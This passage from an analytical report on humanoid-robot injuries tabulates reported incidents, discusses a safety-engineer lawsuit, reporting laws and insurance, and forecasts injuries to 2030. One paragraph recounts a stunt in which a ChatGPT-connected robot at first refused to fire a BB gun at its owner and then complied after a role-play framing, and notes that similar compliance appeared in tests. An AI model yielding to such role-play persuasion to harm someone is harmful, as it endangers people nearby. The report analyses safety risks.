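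Chinese news reports based on interviews with the people involved are better evidence than accounts of viral videos. The most useful are 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) and Legal Daily's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026). Among the video accounts, 快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026) is somewhat stronger because it describes a long livestream. In *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, Landymore (2026) could not independently confirm a video of a robot crashing in Beijing, but found footage of the crash from several angles.

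| Date | Setting and robot | Control | Outcome | Source and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Festival in Tianjin, Unitree H1 | Unclear, perhaps remote | Near miss: lunged at a spectator | OECD, cause disputed |
| By May 2025 | Test in China, Unitree H1 | Balance software | Near miss: thrashed and knocked over a computer | OECD, AI summary of news |
| By July 2025 | Laboratory, Unitree H1 hanging from a crane | Unclear | Near miss: the crane collapsed | OECD, perhaps the same event as in May |
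| Nov 2025 | Museum in Xiangyang, Unitree | Remote | Serious: lost teeth and a facial scar | 紫牛新闻, detailed interviews |
| Dec 2025 | Restaurant opening in Hangzhou, model unknown | Unclear | Fell on a carpet and broke a drinks machine | Legal Daily, interview with the rental firm |
| Dec 2025 | Test in China, Unitree G1 | Copying a person's movements | Minor: kicked an engineer | OECD, AI summary of news |
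| Feb 2026 | Shopping plaza in Chengdu, model unknown | Preset path | Treated: bruised an elderly spectator | 中国新闻周刊, citing earlier reports |
| Mar 2026 | Shopping centre in Linyi, model unknown | Scripted | Treated: hit a boy with its leg | Legal Daily, interview with the rental firm |
| Mar 2026 | Shopping centre in Shaanxi, model unknown | Scripted | Minor: hit a child in the face | OECD, AI summary of news |
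| Apr 2026 | University in Xi'an, model unknown | Scripted | No injury: grabbed a student | OECD, AI summary of news |
| May 2026 | School in Wuhan, model unknown | Remote | No injury: fell and broke its camera | Legal Daily, interview with the rental firm |
| Jun 2026 | Botanical garden in Urumqi, probably Unitree G1 | Scripted | Minor: kicked a boy | AI Incident Database, video and several reports |
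| Aug 2026 | Practice run in Beijing, model unknown | Probably autonomous running | No reported injury: hit a padded wall and sparked | Landymore, unconfirmed video |
| By Sept 2026 | Electronics shop in Russia, model unknown | Unknown | Kicked and punched at a customer, injury unclear | OECD, AI summary of news |
| Oct 2026 | Livestream in Medellín, model disputed | Scripted | Minor: knocked a man down, later broke glass | 快科技, livestream |

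In Medellín, the streamer Westcol was showing off a robot he had bought for more than $100,000 when its swinging arm hit the back of his head. Later, possibly after an operating error, it kicked in the door of a glass cabinet, fell over and twitched until it shut down. 快科技 identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, but its price and its height of 1.7 metres do not fit that model. Westcol called it a T800, the name of a larger EngineAI humanoid.

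The table omits two other reported injuries because their sources are too weak. *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China* (Malayil) mentions that a G1 lost its balance at a performance earlier in 2026 and injured a man's nose. *What Happens When Humanoids Meet Unsuspecting Public?* (Humanoid Intel) cites CBS News for a woman who went to hospital after a humanoid startled her. Including both would raise the total to nine.

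### Scripts and remote controls

Most of these robots were performing movements that engineers had programmed, while an operator stood nearby with a remote control. A former rental worker quoted in Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026) said that a quick learner can operate a common model after an hour or two, and that operators need no licence. An amusement-park manager interviewed by 中国新闻周刊 said anyone who could afford a robot could go into the business. His park uses trained operators, posts a safety officer at each show and clears people away before large movements, but he said such precautions are voluntary.

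A trained operator may still be unable to prevent an injury. In Linyi, staff had put up a safety line and told people to keep back, but a boy climbed over it to touch the robots. The rental firm said its robot could not stop a martial-arts sequence in time after receiving a command. Zhou Di, a robotics engineer interviewed by Yicai, said that many shows do not reduce the force or range of the robot's movements, because that would make the performance less impressive. He also warned that crowds can block the robot's sensors.

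Radio control is another possible source of faults. When a dancing robot hugged a student at Xi'an Eurasia University, organisers blamed interference from drones. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports that staff had to pull the robot away.

In the closest case to an injury caused by a language model, a humanoid called Max fired a BB gun at its owner on video. He had connected the robot to ChatGPT, which refused to shoot him until he asked it to play a robot that wanted to. The video was a stunt for a YouTube channel, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use, but some models in the *SayDo* tests also complied after similar persuasion.

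We can therefore learn little from the list about how dangerous language-controlled robots will be. Few of them operate near the public, so the absence of injuries involving them is weak evidence that they are safe. A robot that can recognise a child standing too close might refuse to start a kick, which would have prevented several of the injuries listed. But it could also cause new injuries by misunderstanding a request.

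### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. According to his complaint, tests showed that Figure's robot could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. If skulls fracture at 2,000 newtons, the low end of the range given earlier, that force would be more than 4,000 newtons. The industrial limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons.

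Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door beside an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the door. He says that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors, and that it dismissed him in September 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court.

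Outsiders cannot easily judge the two sides' accounts of the dismissal, but the refrigerator incident should have left evidence, including the damaged door, the robot's logs and the employee's testimony. If it happened as Gruendel describes, it was a near miss that the public probably would not have heard about without the lawsuit.

### What news reports can show

Seven injuries is a minimum. The former rental worker told Yicai that colleagues' robots had bumped into children at shows, and those bumps are not in the table. Legal Daily found that rental firms usually accept the full cost of an accident to avoid a dispute and protect their business relationships. It reported the March injury in Linyi only in July, based on an interview with someone from the rental firm.

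News coverage also favours incidents filmed in public. A robot that breaks at the waist in front of a crowd can make international news without hurting anyone, while a factory worker's crushed finger may appear only in the employer's records. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) groups several crashes that damaged property. The table has no injuries in factories or ordinary households, but this is not good evidence of safety in either place, because households have very few humanoids and factories control who films inside them.

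Many performers use Unitree's robots, and the company's name attracts readers, so its frequent appearances in the table do not show that its robots are unusually dangerous. AgiBot shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of 2026 but does not appear in the table, perhaps because reporters did not identify its robots or because people used them differently.

Calculating an injury rate would require knowing how many hours robots spent performing. The closest available figure is iiMedia Research's forecast, cited by Yicai, that Chinese robot rentals will exceed 10 billion yuan in 2026, up from 1 billion in 2025. Ten billion yuan would pay for 2 million robot-days at 5,000 yuan per robot per day, or 5 million at 2,000 yuan. Some of those robots are not humanoids, and the forecast may be wrong. Dividing the three injuries graded treated or serious by either number of robot-days would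 give a low rate, but it would omit an unknown number of unreported injuries.

### Agility's 65,000 hours

Agility's fleet has a published denominator but no published injury count to go with it in the company's June announcement. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* (2026) repeats the company's claim that Digit had run for more than 65,000 hours and shown that it could operate "safely and reliably". Suppose there were no injuries at all. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate is then

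3 ÷ 65,000 × 200,000 ≈ 9.2 injuries per 200,000 robot-hours.

If Digit had caused no injuries in the 65,000 hours Agility has reported, the upper limit on its injury rate would still be about twice the usual American warehouse rate of 4 to 5 per 200,000 hours worked. The two rates are not directly comparable, but even a perfect record would not show that an hour with Digit is as safe as an ordinary hour of warehouse work. Lowering the limit to 4.5 would take about 133,000 hours without an injury, roughly twice the reported total. A single injury in 65,000 hours would raise the limit to 14.6.

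A record of no injuries in 65,000 robot-hours would rule out rates above one injury per 21,700 hours, which just excludes the most pessimistic estimate given earlier for factories and warehouses, one per 20,000. It could not distinguish between the more optimistic estimates. At Ohio's rate of one treated injury per 850,000 hours, the expected number in 65,000 hours is 0.08, and a fleet with twenty times that rate would still have about a 22% chance of no injuries. These hours are also weak evidence about Digit 5 because the robots were fenced off for most of them.

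Outsiders may be able to check part of the record by searching OSHA's injury data for Digit's host sites. Large American warehouses have to send OSHA details of each recordable injury every year, and OSHA publishes much of this information. But OSHA's descriptions may not identify the machine. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reproduces one from 2019 that mentions a "robotic arm" but not its maker or model. If a humanoid caused a similar injury, its entry could be equally vague.

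### Who has to report an injury

Several laws, none specific to humanoids, could apply when a humanoid injures someone, depending on who was hurt, who owned the robot and whether it was defective.

| Rule | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace rules (OSHA) | Employer | An employee's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
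| US Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Maker, importer, distributor or retailer | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours after obtaining the information |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturer | An accident with a consumer product that causes death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A death or serious harm that the system caused | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
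| China's rules on recalls of consumer products | Producer or other business that handles the product | A product that has caused or may cause death, serious injury or major property loss | 2 working days |
| China's rules on work accidents | Head of the business | An accident that causes death or serious injury | 1 hour |

OSHA's rule covers only employees, so a warehouse must report a worker's amputation but not a visitor's. Employers must also record milder injuries that need more than first aid, though many small firms are exempt. No employer has to record an incident in which a robot only frightened or narrowly missed a worker.

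The American consumer rule requires a company to make a judgement about its product. If it is unsure whether it must notify the regulator, CPSC, it can usually investigate for up to 10 working days. If a NEO nudged a grandmother and she fell and broke her hip, 1X would have to decide whether the accident revealed a defect or an unreasonable risk, or whether the family had used the robot wrongly. The family can file a complaint with CPSC but does not have to. If neither the family nor a remote operator tells 1X, it may not know about the accident.

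The EU's product-safety rule is stricter, because manufacturers must report a serious accident once they know of it, even if nobody has found a defect. A broken hip would count. But the rule applies to consumer products, so it would not cover a humanoid designed and sold only for factories.

The EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems does not yet cover AI in machinery. The original law set the start date as August 2027, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028. Even then, the duty would cover only robots whose AI counts as high-risk. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission. This could cover an injury that a robot caused while such a model was choosing its actions, but the model's provider would first have to learn of the injury from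 the robot's maker or owner.

The Chinese rules seem not to cover many injuries at robot shows. A robot that a museum buys for performances may not count as a consumer product, and a child's bruise is not serious enough for the work-accident rules. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want safety assessments and accident reports for robots in shopping centres, scenic areas and schools. According to Yicai, one Beijing development zone is piloting approvals for commercial robot shows, with safety officers and electronic fences to contain the robots. Approval could become a way to collect accident reports, much as permits gave California power over Cruise.

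None of these rules works like the US order that makes robotaxi companies report crashes regardless of fault. Four kinds of event can therefore escape all of them:

- A robot bruises or cuts a spectator, and the operator pays for treatment.
- An operator's mistake injures someone at a show, and nobody finds a defect in the robot.
- A household robot causes a minor injury, and the family does not tell the manufacturer.
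- A robot falls or strikes out close to someone but misses.

Near-miss data would be especially useful while serious injuries are too rare to give a reliable rate. A manufacturer could log every fall and whether anyone was within two metres, but no rule in the table requires this.

### Insurers and the question of fault

After a road accident in China, the police issue a document that divides the blame. Luo Sikai, a lawyer interviewed by Yicai, said that there is usually no such document for robot accidents, so victims who cannot agree on compensation have to go to court. The company that employs a careless operator would normally be liable, and the venue may share responsibility if it failed to keep spectators safe. The manufacturer would pay only if there was evidence of a defect in the robot.

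A defect may be hard to prove. Zhu Haifeng, of the testing company TÜV SÜD, told Yicai (*机器人出事故谁担责？*, 2026) that a humanoid's hardware and software come from many companies, which makes the source of a failure difficult to trace. If only the manufacturer keeps a detailed log, it may also hold the best evidence of whether it was at fault. Zhu also said that many humanoids have no emergency-stop button, partly because running up to a robot to press one could put a person in more danger.

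Insurers could demand such evidence before paying, but robot insurance is only beginning. On April 17, 2026, the Chinese insurer PICC settled what Legal Daily calls the country's first claim on a policy for AI-controlled robots. PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan, less than $900, for a rental robot that had fallen over. Most of the rental firms Legal Daily interviewed did not know how to insure a robot.

Policies that cover injuries to other people exist, but an insurance employee told Yicai that her company sells few of them and negotiates the terms case by case. Luo added that insurers have almost no past claims to base prices on, and that manufacturers may not want to share their data. Old claims also become less useful when new models have different hardware and software.

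If more rental firms bought liability cover, insurers would know how many robots they insured and how many people made claims. They could then calculate an injury rate per insured robot-year. That rate would leave out cases where a rental firm paid a family directly, and insurers would have to publish their figures before anyone else could use them.

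## Estimating fleets and injuries to 2030

On middle assumptions, people will be using about 364,000 humanoid robots at the end of 2030, and the robots will injure about 4,000 people a year badly enough to need treatment. The number of injuries could be ten times higher or lower. Only about 6% of them would happen in homes, because most humanoids will be in workplaces and public places.

For each setting, the calculation multiplies the number of robots in use by hours per robot and by injuries per robot-hour. Nobody has measured several of these inputs. Numbers marked "assumed" are the author's judgement.

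### Total shipments

By Counterpoint's count, makers shipped about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and will have shipped about 54,000 in 2026 if the fourth quarter matches the third. Robots shipped before 2025 add little to the fleet. IDC counted about 18,000 shipments in 2025, up 508% on the year before (CGTN, 2026), which implies only about 3,000 in 2024.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in shipments from 2027 (assumed) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
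| Shipped in 2030 | 54,000 | 273,000 | 864,000 |
| Shipped from 2025 to the end of 2027 | 124,000 | 151,000 | 178,000 |
| Shipped from 2025 to the end of 2030 | 286,000 | 728,000 | 1.69 million |
| Cost in 2030 of a robot that costs $20,000 now | $13,500 | $10,900 | $8,900 |

The last row uses the 15% learning rate of Unitree's robot dogs. All three paths pass 100,000 robots during 2027, in line with the forecast in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026).

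Makers already ship 16,000 robots a quarter, or 64,000 a year, so on the low path sales would fall a little and then stay flat. That could happen if laboratories and entertainers have bought most of the robots they need and humanoids still don't save factories money.

Shipments in the first half of 2026 were 432% higher than a year earlier, according to IDC data in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), which is far above the middle path's 50% growth. But Waymo also grew rapidly before it slowed. The middle path ends at about half of the 510,000 shipments that IDC forecasts for 2030. It is also well below the 446,000 that Morgan Stanley forecasts for China alone, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange article. Both forecasts depend on factories and shops becoming the main buyers, which is uncertain because GXO has not yet seen a return. Still, analysts have sometimes been too cautious about the near future,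 so 50% could be too low.

The high path grows slightly more slowly than Bank of America's forecast requires. Cheaper hardware would help, but buyers would not take 864,000 robots in a year unless many of the machines did useful work. Total shipments have about a one in ten chance of ending up below the low path and about the same chance of ending up above the high path (both assumed).

### Deliveries to homes

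Home sales need their own estimate because current shipments provide little information about them. The table separates robots that people buy for chores from small ones they buy to play with or program.

| Delivered to homes worldwide (assumed) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chore robots by the end of 2027 | 300 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Chore robots by the end of 2030 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
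| Small humanoids, share of all shipments | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Small humanoids by the end of 2027 | 2,500 | 7,600 | 17,800 |
| Small humanoids by the end of 2030 | 5,700 | 36,000 | 169,000 |

The middle figures for chore robots come from the Bass curve with p = 0.0001. This is a quarter of the value that would fit if every NEO reservation became an American sale in the first year. Starting in 2027, the curve gives about 3,100 American homes after one year and 21,000 after four. The table includes an assumed number in other countries that is nearly as large by 2030. Three thousand robots would be 30% of one year's capacity at 1X's factory, a delivery ratio close to UBTECH's.

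On the low path, 1X delivers 3% of its capacity in 2027, which is within the 1% to 9% of its 2025 target that Tesla reached. Tesla adds no robots to this path before 2028. The driverless-car timeline also supports low numbers. At Waymo's pace, robots that do chores without a remote operator would reach 1,000 homes only in about 2031, so most of the 5,000 would need operators.

The high path uses p = 0.0005, slightly higher than the reservations could justify. It requires 1X to expand its factory roughly on schedule and at least one other maker to sell robots in large numbers.

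Public forecasters have been much more optimistic. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) shows an estimate of 3.47 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031, based on 23 forecasters. An earlier version, which closed in November 2024, had a median of 4.7 million, with half of the forecasts between 1.6 and 11.3 million. The newer estimate is 87 times the middle path's 40,000 chore robots and exceeds the 2.9 million humanoids of all kinds that Bank of America projects from 2025 to 2030. It deserves little weight because it comes from so few forecasters and there has been so little sign of home deliveries since.

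Price is a weaker reason to doubt rapid home sales. Metaculus forecasters give a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). NEO's announced price is already at that level, but it does not yet work reliably.

### Robots in use

A robot counts as in use here if somebody regularly switches it on, whether or not it does anything useful. The calculation assumes that half the humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 are in use, which is the middle of the 25% to 75% range given earlier for factory and warehouse robots. According to Nexithon Technologies, Agility's management has described a model in which one robot earns revenue for five years. The share in use would be higher if most humanoids lasted that long, but stored and abandoned robots lower it.

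Outside homes, the robots divide about evenly between workplaces and public places. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that entertainment, data production and research together made up just over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* gives separate shares of 2025 revenue, 26% for entertainment and 22% for data production. Dividing the 60% in that proportion gives about 32% for entertainment and 28% for data and research. Adding service and guidance (19%) to entertainment puts 51% of robots in public places. Adding manufacturing and logistics (18%) to data and research puts 46% in workplaces, which here include laboratories. The calculation assumes an even split to 2030.

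| Robots in use | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, end of 2027 | 1,400 | 5,300 | 16,000 |
| Workplaces, end of 2027 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 36,000 |
| Public places, end of 2027 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 36,000 |
| Homes, end of 2030 | 5,400 | 38,000 | 185,000 |
| Workplaces, end of 2030 | 69,000 | 163,000 | 330,000 |
| Public places, end of 2030 | 69,000 | 163,000 | 330,000 |

The paths hardly differ in 2027 except in homes, because customers will have received about half of that year's fleet by the end of 2026.

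### Three estimates of the injury rate

The common unit is injuries that need treatment (including serious and fatal ones) per million robot-hours. Converting yearly rates to this unit requires hours of use, which are assumed to be 1,500 a year in workplaces, 365 in homes and 500 in public places. The workplace figure is a little less than one weekday shift because many laboratory robots run only occasionally.

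Ohio's insurance claims for industrial robots gave one injury per 8,500 hours with someone within reach, or 118 per million such hours. If someone is within reach for an assumed 5% of running time in workplaces, 25% in homes and 50% in public places, the rates are 5.9, 29 and 59 injuries per million running hours. The workplace share is low because many industrial humanoids will stay behind barriers. New Market Pitch reports that every Digit robot now in use works in a cage or separate zone because it cannot detect people, and that the safety standard for such robots is three to four years from ratification.

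Injury rates for household products (mowers, hoverboards and falling furniture) suggest one injury per 200 robot-years. At the annual hours of use assumed for each setting, that is 14 injuries per million robot-hours in homes, 10 in public places and 3.3 in workplaces.

The estimate of injuries from task failures multiplies failures per hour by the share of running time with someone in reach and by an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that a failure then injures that person. Two factory trials give very different failure rates. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* reports that a pair of Xiaomi robots fitting nuts on a car assembly line had a 90.2% success rate over three hours. With a 76-second cycle, that is about 4.6 failures an hour. PIABOT's robot made no errors in eight hours, so by the rule of three its failure rate could be as high as 0.375 an hour. These rates give 23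 and 1.9 injuries per million hours, with a geometric mean of 6.6.

If a home robot is assumed to attempt ten tasks an hour and fail at one, it would cause 25 injuries per million hours. A robot in a public place would cause 50 per million hours, assuming it falls or makes a wrong movement once an hour.

| Injuries per million robot-hours | Industrial robots | Household products | Task failures | Weights (assumed) | Rate used |
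|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 60%, 10%, 30% | 6 |
| Homes | 29 | 14 | 25 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 18 |
| Public places | 59 | 10 | 50 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 28 |

The rate is a weighted geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by multiples. For workplaces, the rate is 5.9^0.6 × 3.3^0.1 × 6.6^0.3 ≈ 5.8, rounded to 6.

Industrial robots get the most weight in workplaces, and household products get the most in homes, because the settings and people are similar. Neither matches a crowd at a show, so they share the weight in public places. Task failures get only 20% there because a scripted kick can injure a spectator even when the robot performs it perfectly.

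The estimates for homes are within a factor of about two of each other, but this agreement is partly a coincidence of the assumptions. If one failure in 1,000 injured someone instead of one in 10,000, the task-failure estimate for homes would be 250 per million. Each rate used could therefore be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction (assumed).

### Expected injuries

A further 5% of the injuries are assumed to be serious but not fatal. This is lower than the 7% of Ohio claims that involved permanent disability, because industrial arms are stronger than humanoids. One injury in 2,500 is assumed to be fatal, which is close to the ratio for furniture and televisions that tip over.

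For homes at the end of 2030, the middle calculation is

38,200 robots × 365 hours × 18 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 251 injuries a year.

The ranges combine the errors in fleet, injury rate and severity by taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms, which assumes the errors are independent. For workplaces in 2030, a fleet error of a factor of about 2.2 and a rate error of a factor of 10 combine to a factor of about 11. The true value should have roughly a one in ten chance of being above each range and the same chance of being below it.

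| Injuries per year | Needing treatment | Serious | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fleet at the end of 2027** | | | |
| Homes | 35 (3 to 480) | 1.7 (0.1 to 26) | 0.014 (0.001 to 0.3) |
| Workplaces | 320 (32 to 3,200) | 16 (1 to 180) | 0.13 (0.01 to 2) |
| Public places | 490 (49 to 4,900) | 25 (2 to 270) | 0.20 (0.01 to 3) |
| All | 840 (84 to 8,400) | 42 (4 to 470) | 0.34 (0.02 to 6) |
| **Fleet at the end of 2030** | | | |
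| Homes | 250 (14 to 4,600) | 13 (0.6 to 250) | 0.10 (0.004 to 3) |
| Workplaces | 1,470 (130 to 17,000) | 73 (6 to 920) | 0.59 (0.03 to 11) |
| Public places | 2,280 (200 to 26,000) | 114 (9 to 1,400) | 0.91 (0.05 to 17) |
| All | 4,000 (350 to 46,000) | 200 (16 to 2,500) | 1.6 (0.09 to 30) |

The ranges for all settings assume that the errors in the three injury rates are in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the totals would be somewhat less uncertain.

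In the middle case, about one robot in 90 injures someone badly enough to need treatment each year. The table's figure of 0.59 workplace deaths a year roughly agrees with a separate estimate. At the industrial rate of one death per 460 million robot-hours, 163,000 humanoids each running 1,500 hours a year would kill about 0.53 people annually.

### The chance of a death in a home

If the expected number of deaths is λ and deaths occur independently, the chance of at least one is

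P = 1 − e^(−λ).

λ for a period is the sum of its yearly values. If the home fleet grows by a constant percentage between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, the middle path has about 73,500 robot-years from 2027 to 2030. That amounts to 26.8 million robot-hours, which gives about 480 injuries and λ = 0.19.

| Chance of at least one death in a home | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
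| Low path | 0.4% | 3% |
| Middle path | 1.4% | 18% |
| High path | 4% | 57% |

These figures hold the injury rate fixed, so the middle path's 18% is too low as an overall forecast. An injury rate ten times higher would raise the chance to 85%, while one ten times lower would reduce it to about 2%. The increase is much larger than the decrease, so averaging over the full spread of fleet sizes, injury rates and death ratios gives a higher chance, about 35%.

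The expected number of deaths in any setting by the end of 2030, λ, is about 3.5, which by itself would mean a 97% chance of at least one death. Averaging over the same kinds of uncertainty lowers that chance to about 75%, because the most optimistic combinations of assumptions still produce no deaths.

Battery fires could make a first death in a home more likely than calculated, since the injury rates mostly reflect falls and blows. A recall after an early serious injury could make it less likely.

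### Injuries that become public

The public will hear about only a small share of these injuries. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the press reported three injuries needing treatment that happened at public venues, including the serious one in Xiangyang. Under the same assumptions, about 7,700 humanoids were in use in public places around the middle of that period. At 500 hours each, they would have run for 3.8 million hours and caused about 107 injuries. On that basis, the press reported about 3% of the injuries.

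The press may instead have reported a larger share of fewer injuries. If half of the injuries became public, there were six in total, and the true rate was 1.6 per million hours instead of 28. Reporting is clearly incomplete, since the Xiangyang and Linyi injuries took months to reach the press. But 97% is a large share to go unreported when injuries happen in front of crowds with phones, so the estimated rate for public places is probably more likely to be too high than too low.

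More severe injuries are easier to discover. The model estimates about five serious injuries in public places over the same year, of which one became known. Workplace injuries can stay in official files. A report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes a victim's open wound on the left hand, an injury that reporters found in a 2021 filing to Travis County, Texas, and federal regulators. It also describes, with details from the police, the death of a South Korean worker whom a robot apparently mistook for a box of peppers. Almost every death will probably become public.

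If the press reports 3% of injuries in public places and that share stays the same, it would report about 70 of the 2,280 in 2030. The share could fall as humanoids become common and a kick is no longer newsworthy, so the number of press reports could stay flat while injuries rose.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how the estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values. With every input at its middle value, the estimate is 4,000 injuries a year at the end of 2030.

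| Input (middle value) | Lower and higher values (assumed) | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| All injury rates | One tenth, ten times | 400 to 40,000 |
| Yearly hours of a robot in a public place (500) | 250, 2,000 | 2,900 to 10,800 |
| Fleet path (middle) | Low, high | 1,600 to 8,800 |
| Chance that a failure injures a person in reach (1 in 10,000) | 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 to 6,900 |
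| Share of shipped robots in use (50%) | 25%, 75% | 2,000 to 6,000 |
| Home fleet only (38,000) | 5,400, 185,000 | 3,800 to 5,000 |
| Public places' share of robots outside homes (50%) | 25%, 75% | 3,600 to 4,400 |

Better data on injuries per hour would therefore improve the forecast more than better shipment counts would. The forecast also depends heavily on how many hours robots operate in public. A robot that dances at weekend events may run 250 hours a year, while one that guides museum visitors every day could run 2,000.

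The division of robots between workplaces and public places hardly changes the estimated number of injuries, because workplace robots have lower hourly injury rates but run for three times as many hours. This makes it less important whether Counterpoint Research's forecast of January 2026 is right. The firm expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of installations in 2027, four times the share that manufacturing and logistics received in the first half of 2026.

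A given percentage change in the number of home robots or in the fatal share of injuries affects the estimate of home deaths as much as the same percentage change in the injury rate.

### Observations that should change the forecast

Some of the assumptions can soon be checked. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* reports that 1X plans to deliver NEO to its first private American customers by the end of 2026. A delay of a few weeks would matter little, but a delay to mid-2027 would make 3,000 home deliveries in 2027 unlikely. For workplaces, Jiang Han of the Pangoal Institution told TechNode (2026) that repeat orders and payback periods show whether robots solve real problems. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility had nine committed customer facilities in October and wants up to 25 by the end of 2027.

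| Date | Observation | Change to the forecast (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2027 | No paying household has a NEO | Use the low path for homes |
| End of June 2027 | Half-year shipments below 27,000 | Use the low path for total shipments |
| End of June 2027 | Half-year shipments above 54,000 | Use the high path for total shipments |
| End of 2027 | Makers have delivered 10,000 chore robots to homes | Raise chore robots in 2030 from 40,000 to about 130,000 |
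| End of 2027 | Agility has 25 facilities and GXO reports a return | Move workplaces halfway to the high path |
| End of 2027 | A humanoid has killed someone in a home | Raise the home death rate about tenfold |
| End of 2028 | Remote operators still control home robots for a quarter of the time | Move homes halfway to the low path |

The most useful data would be an injury count published together with robot-hours. Suppose a rental company carefully logged 1 million hours in public places and found five injuries that needed treatment. The 95% interval for its rate would be 1.6 to 11.7 injuries per million hours, well below the 28 used here. If its robots and venues were typical, the middle estimate for public places in 2030 would fall from 2,280 injuries a year to about 400. Finding 100 injuries instead would raise the estimate to about 8,200.

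Workplaces would need a longer record because their expected injury rate is lower. If a fleet had no injuries in 1 million hours, the upper limit on its injury rate would be 3 per million hours, half the rate used here. Agility could reach 1 million hours in a year if about 670 of its robots each ran 1,500 hours in spaces shared with people.
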